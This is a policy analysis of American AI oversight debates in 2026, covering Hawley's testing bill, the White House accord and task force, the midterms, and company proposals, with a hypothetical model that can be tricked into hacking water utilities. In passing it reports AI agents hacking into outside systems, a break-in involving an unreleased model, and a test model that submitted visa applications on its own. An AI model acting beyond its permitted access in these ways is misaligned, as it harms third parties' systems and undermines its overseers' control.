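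Hawley's bill would make testing mandatory but would not require government approval. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model that can be tricked into breaking into water utilities, is large enough to be covered. Its developer would have to cooperate with testing before giving Heron to partners on 1 May. If the testers found the trick, they would describe it in a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the model. The developer could then ignore the report and sell Heron on 1 June, because the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests.

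The bill could lead to approval later, though. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for dealing with AI far more capable than people, and the bill lists nationalisation as one. The published passages of the Humans First letter contain nothing so drastic.

Hawley's bill suits the populists better than their own letter in one respect. It would have the Energy Department gather data on the likelihood of several harms, including a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". But the department would struggle to predict job losses from laboratory tests, since those losses depend on how employers choose to use a model.

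The bill also allows more oversight of companies than a review just before release would. It covers developers once they take steps to begin a training run, so officials could ask for material while a model was still in development. They might have learned something about the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, if it was large enough to be covered.

The size threshold, like the spending threshold that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, could miss a dangerous model trained cheaply. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. Storing the weights of several frontier models in one department would also create an attractive target for foreign spies, and the bill has no specific rules for protecting the weights.

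The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, listed no further action as of June 2026. In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Hawley was glad that the administration was already doing some informal testing, and said he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

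Two House Republicans backed other kinds of requirements. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Jay Obernolte had a bill with Lori Trahan on catastrophic risks, by then called the Frontier Act. Trahan promoted it at a Washington event where Steve Bannon also spoke, and said it should "just be the start". The bill would still suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and several of the letter's supporters would find that hard to accept.

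### Banks and the voluntary review

Senator Jim Banks wrote to five senior officials on 13 May (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He praised their handling of Mythos and criticised both a laissez-faire approach and "extremely heavy-handed" ones that would give up the American lead over China. He also asked when companies should be "expected or mandated" to share their models, and what would happen if one stopped cooperating "for financial or political reasons". The Humans First signatories made much the same point when they wrote that companies could not be trusted to police themselves, but Banks did not say that he favoured a mandate.

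He wrote again the week Trump signed the June order. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he broadly supported the order and saw it as a blueprint for dealing with risks beyond cyberattacks. He asked the administration to consider that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to account for that in any voluntary testing.

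The order's cyber threshold could miss such a model, which might be only moderately good at hacking. In his May letter, Banks said this kind of AI might be the most important threshold anyone had described, and that America must cross it before China does. Testing would at least let the government know how close American companies were to crossing it.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Banks turned his attention to AI models that companies hadn't released. In a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August, he adopted the America First Policy Institute's warning about "undisclosed models" and asked how a "FINRA for AI" might oversee them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. A similar body for AI could inspect companies regularly instead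 of waiting for them to release a model, but Banks didn't say whether membership would be compulsory.

Banks also had a useful answer to the argument that safety rules help China. He argued that if a policy is worth adopting even when China cheats, the United States loses nothing by proposing that both countries adopt it. Securing a model's weights against theft is a good example. This test is less helpful for a rule that delays releases, because how much the delay hurts the United States depends partly on what Chinese developers do in the meantime.

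Senator Budd defended CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, after The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining it in. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked the officials to let it continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Publishing that research helps American companies avoid the models, which a classified report can't do. Budd did not ask for compulsory tests, but he wanted a more open system than the one the administration was building.

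### Cruz, the sandbox and the Senate talks

Cruz announced his own proposal, the SANDBOX Act, at a Senate hearing in September 2025. It would set up a "regulatory sandbox" in the White House science office, letting companies try out AI products with some of the usual rules suspended while officials watch. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, supported the idea, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. At the same hearing, he told Cruz that differing state laws favour large technology companies because they have "armies of lawyers".

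The sandbox could help a firm whose medical or financial software runs into a rule written before such software existed. It would not affect Heron's launch, because no federal rule requires Heron's developer to have it tested. But if Congress passed a testing requirement, a broadly worded sandbox might let developers apply for exemptions from it. Applying also takes lawyers, so the sandbox would not necessarily help small companies more than large ones.

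By September 2026 Cruz was also negotiating a bill that would impose new requirements. He was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was also involved. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), apparently describing the same talks, reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported. Cruz's 2025 proposal puts him among the opponents of new requirements, but these talks make his position less clear.

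*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result of the talks would let the industry police itself. OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. The critics' fear is reasonable if the government would see only the evidence companies choose to supply, because a developer can't report a danger it hasn't found.

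The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not vote before the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. He told Everett and Gold he was "frustrated by that" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

In the House, Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Neither Hawley's bill nor the Frontier Act would impose a moratorium, so his China argument was stronger against a pause than against testing. Two weeks later he joined Trump and several technology executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

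### Two sets of interviews

In mid-September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". When reporters asked Republicans in Congress whether they agreed, more than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarised their answers on 18 September. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "The Terminator risk", his term for the risk of AI systems becoming something like an independent species. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier".

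Five days later, the Republicans quoted in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) sounded very different. Cruz said there appeared to have been a lot of "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that the companies wanted rules to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, people who asked him to regulate them were really saying, "I don't want any competition". Budd wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

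Neither set of interviews can show what most of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress thought. Raw Story's reporter, Matt Laslo, questioned senators in the Capitol's halls and an elevator, and quoted three of them. The summary of MS NOW's canvass doesn't say how many lawmakers its reporters approached, so "more than a dozen" could be most of those who answered or a small share. Members who disagreed with the president may also have preferred to avoid the question, or may have been the most eager to talk.

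MS NOW's interviewees rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, while Raw Story's doubted the motives of companies that warned about it. A senator could consistently do both, and Budd came close to doing so when he defended government testing in June and questioned the companies' warnings in September.

Republicans who took the risk seriously did not necessarily support vetting. Tillis thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself through "a kind of Manhattan Project", and that Congress could later put some of the results into law. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America", a judgement about voters rather than AI. Several Republicans, including Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York, said Congress had a legitimate role in regulating the technology.

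That week the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs and then left until after the election. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

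Analysts disagreed about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. Hashim's (2026) analysis for Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology.

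Some polling and election results support the second view. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. She also reports that all 11 candidates opposed by two populist political committees lost. But those voters may have chosen the party they would have chosen anyway, and the candidates may have lost for other reasons, particularly in an election with such large swings.

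The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures on data centres, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases. A Republican could reasonably conclude that siding with the builders of a local data centre is risky. The results are much weaker evidence of whether voters want the government to approve AI models, because that wasn't on the ballot.

Republicans also learned that they had less reason than they had thought to fear industry-funded advertisements if they voted for testing. By Gage's count, committees on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while those that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed network, lost in South Carolina, which Hashim called the only competitive race it had entered.

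Hashim expected Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that was stronger than the Frontier Act and required testing and approval of the most powerful models. Such a law would give the signatories most of what they asked for. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might have 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills need, and he thought the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump.

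Four Republican senators seems achievable for a testing bill, given Hawley's position and Banks's interest in the subject, but less certain for an approval bill, which neither has endorsed. Some of Trump's Republican critics will also be gone, including Tillis, who is retiring. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Even with 56 senators and the 261 representatives that Hashim gave as their upper limit, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

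Hawley will have to reintroduce his bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Its prospects in committee should improve, because Cruz's likely successor as Commerce Committee chair is Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat. In October she set out principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She has said she would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard were too weak, which could cost her the support of the Republicans who most want preemption.

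## Did Trump move towards the signers' position in the autumn of 2026?

Trump moved a little. In September 2026 he dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity, and by November he was willing to accept "guardrails". Over the same months his officials got six companies to promise safety teams and outside auditors, and told AI developers to report dangerous incidents. But he did not make testing or government approval compulsory, and on 19 November he said his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation".

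### What Trump said

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He was at odds with the industry as well as the populists. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, published the next day, contrasted the AI chief executives calling for a slowdown with Trump, who wanted acceleration.

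The remark was about human extinction, whereas the Humans First signatories had stressed more immediate dangers such as bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. A president could think extinction far-fetched and still want to know whether a new model can break into a water utility, which was partly why Trump had signed the June order.

In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). That condition matters more than his acceptance of guardrails, because the same worry about China had led him to call off the signing of a voluntary order in May. He had reportedly already discussed guardrails with Xi Jinping that month, the week before he cancelled the signing.

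Trump's remark of 19 November was the least encouraging for the signatories. He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but rejected robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His audience may partly explain his bluntness, because American companies also have to follow foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act, and his administration wanted other governments to keep their rules light. Even so, a system of government approval would very likely count as robust regulation.

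Trump's tone changed more than his position did. The three remarks are consistent, because someone who thinks the worst fears are exaggerated can accept voluntary precautions by companies and still oppose binding rules.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies that day to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX by December.

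Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems by themselves.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
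- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In some ways the accord is closer to the letter than the June order is. It addresses biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and it applies while a company is still training a model, so it covers some of the internal use that worried the letter's signatories.

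But an audit of controls is different from a test of a model. Suppose the accord had existed in March, when the developer of Heron, our hypothetical model that can be tricked into breaking into water utilities, finished training it. An auditor might confirm that the developer had followed a sensible procedure for finding dangerous abilities, even though nobody had discovered the trick. If the auditor did find the trick, it would tell the developer's board, and the company would decide whether to go ahead with the 1 June launch.

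The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The letter's signatories had warned him in May against trusting the companies to police themselves, and he had disagreed.

The signatories of the accord did acknowledge that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as a declaration of victory. The signatories' statement about future laws did not commit them to supporting any, so Sacks had little reason to object to it.

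### The task force

Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks among its members. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

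Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Church leaders had been the largest group to sign the Humans First letter, so some of them might now be consulted. They would still have less influence than Sacks, who is a member of the task force.

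The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the 120 days run from that date, so they would end on 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, a leading opponent of approval, co-chairs the advisers' council, so he may help write that report too. According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

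The administration had already acted on one incident, though. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated".

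Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Giving the job to the Pentagon is awkward because the department fell out badly with Anthropic earlier in the year, and the first case was Anthropic's. The incident was real and other companies received the same instruction, but developers will report more candidly if they trust the people who read their reports.

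No new law requires companies to report, and the leaders did not say what would happen to one that didn't. Such a company would still have reason to worry after what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Incident reports could help the government a lot, particularly if one company's accident reveals a weakness that others share. But they can't replace testing before release, because Heron's developer would have nothing to report until somebody found the trick, perhaps by using it against a real water utility.

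### The deadlines for auditors

The accord set no deadlines. On 3 December task force officials met the six companies and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

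The commitment on boards is looser. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

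The dates make the accord easier to check. In January reporters can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain itself. But the companies have only promised to hire auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure a company against.

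Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow common accounting standards, and a regulator can punish them. The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop their own standards. An auditor that wants to keep its client may be reluctant to call the client's controls inadequate, especially without an outside standard to support its judgement.

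Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the deadlines carry no penalties, so a developer that hired its auditor in March instead of December would probably suffer only embarrassment. Older laws could still apply in an extreme case. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is another of the task force's vice chairs, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk action by the commission.

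The table sets the autumn's measures beside the stricter options.

| Arrangement | Who checks | If a company doesn't comply | If somebody finds Heron's trick in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, with the December deadlines | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | No legal penalty | The developer decides whether to launch |
| Task force's instruction to report incidents | Officials, after the company tells them | No stated penalty | Officials expect the developer to report the trick and fix it |
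| Mandatory testing, as in Senator Josh Hawley's bill | The Energy Department | It can't deploy the model and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day | The department reports the danger, but the developer can still launch |
| Government approval, as in the Humans First letter | Officials, though the letter names no agency | Not stated | Heron stays off the market until officials permit its release |

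An outside auditor with good access could learn more about Heron than a government tester who had the model for a week. The accord might therefore make some models safer, even though it falls well short of Hawley's bill and depends on the companies' goodwill.

### Bannon and Sanders share a stage

Meanwhile, the populists were looking for allies outside Trump's coalition. On 15 September, the day after the "hoax" remark, Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and one of its staff had signed the May letter.

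Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. He also planned to introduce a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Here the term means AI far more capable than people, though the White House now uses it for AI in general. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" and challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want guardrails.

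Bannon agreed with Sanders about the industry's power, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But he wanted nearly the opposite on China, calling for the United States to "quarantine" its entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, with no chip sales and no theft of American technology. He turned to domestic rules only after that.

The May letter had largely not addressed the objection that China would overtake the United States while American companies waited for approval, but Sanders and Bannon each had an answer to it. Sanders wanted both countries to stop together, which would require each to be able to check on the other. Bannon wanted to slow China down by denying it American technology. That would gain less time if Sacks was right that Chinese models were only about six months behind, and the controls would have to stop smuggled chips as well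 as legal sales. Trump was closer to Sanders than to Bannon in this one respect, because he was talking to Xi about AI.

Groups can campaign together more easily for "more human control" than for a specific bill. Curi found that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on which ones. Approval before release is also a much smaller demand than a pause or a ban. A senator who supports Sanders's treaty might consider approval inadequate, while a conservative who signed the May letter might think the treaty would benefit China.

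Amy Kremer had reasons to be wary of the alliance. Humans First had already split from its own liberal wing, and its October platform was much closer to Bannon's speech than to Sanders's. If she still hoped to change Trump's mind by praising his leadership, appearing beside a senator who had just called him ignorant would not have helped.

### The company leaders

Company leaders changed their public positions more than Trump did. In September Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

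Musk's support was the most surprising because he had reportedly helped persuade Trump to drop the voluntary May draft, though he denies this. If the report was right, he may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents. But he could also have consistently held both positions. A company might dislike a review that lets officials examine its unreleased model but still accept a slowdown that binds every leading developer, because the slowdown would not put it behind its competitors.

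In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

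Amodei's plan would restrict more of a company's work than a rule about public release would. If Heron were much stronger than the developer's previous model, a rule covering only public release would let the developer use Heron to build its successor as soon as training ended in March, so long as it did not sell Heron. Under Amodei's plan, that work might have to wait until May or June, which would give people time to discover what Heron can do before it influences a more powerful model.

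Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The suspicion is reasonable in general, and resident evaluators would burden a newcomer that had just reached the frontier more than Anthropic, which can afford them. But the wait would apply to companies with much stronger models than before, which are mostly the leaders, so a start-up far behind them would not have to wait. The effect on competition would depend heavily on how Congress decided which developers to cover.

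The charge is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's praise for the accord, under which six large companies develop the safety standards among themselves and hire the people who judge their compliance. If the danger is that big developers will write rules to suit themselves, the accord gives them more opportunity to do so than a law passed by Congress would.

Amodei and the letter's signatories now agreed that the government should be able to stop a developer. His support may not have helped them much with the president. Basu described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and Sacks could now present government approval as something Anthropic wanted.

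### Why did the tone change?

The security incidents are the best-supported explanation. The accord's signatories promised to keep their models from hacking into outside systems, and Mascellino links that wording to disclosures by three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The task force's first instruction to companies followed another incident, and on 3 December the White House repeated the concern about unexpected access to computer systems. But the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and in September Trump was still calling the worst fears a hoax. The incidents therefore explain what his officials asked of companies better than they explain his own change of language.

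The timing of the accord is consistent with pressure from company leaders. Two weeks before the signing, the Washington Examiner reported that AI leaders were looking for an argument that would work on Trump and had settled on "Your billions are in danger without guardrails" (Crilly, 2026, in *AI leaders find message for Trump*). The report does not show that this argument worked. Still, Trump had listened to Sacks and possibly to other technology executives in May, and the accord gave the industry a form of safety policy it could run itself.

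Polls are a weaker explanation. Large majorities of Republicans already supported testing in May, when Trump cancelled an order that would have set up voluntary testing. The AP-NORC poll in which most Republicans said AI was developing too fast came out on 8 October, after he had signed the accord and announced the task force. The White House may have had more worrying private polls, but nobody has reported any.

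The midterms could have encouraged Trump to look more careful. He signed the accord five weeks before the vote, and a ceremony with six technology leaders did not require him to give anything up. If voters were his main reason, the Republican defeat on 3 November should have pushed him further. Instead, he rejected robust regulation 16 days later, and in December his officials added dates to promises the companies had already made.

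The talks with China may best explain why Trump became comfortable with the word "guardrails". After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details. A limit that binds both countries avoids his usual objection because America would keep its lead. It would help the letter's signatories only if it required American companies to submit their models for approval, and neither government has described such a requirement.
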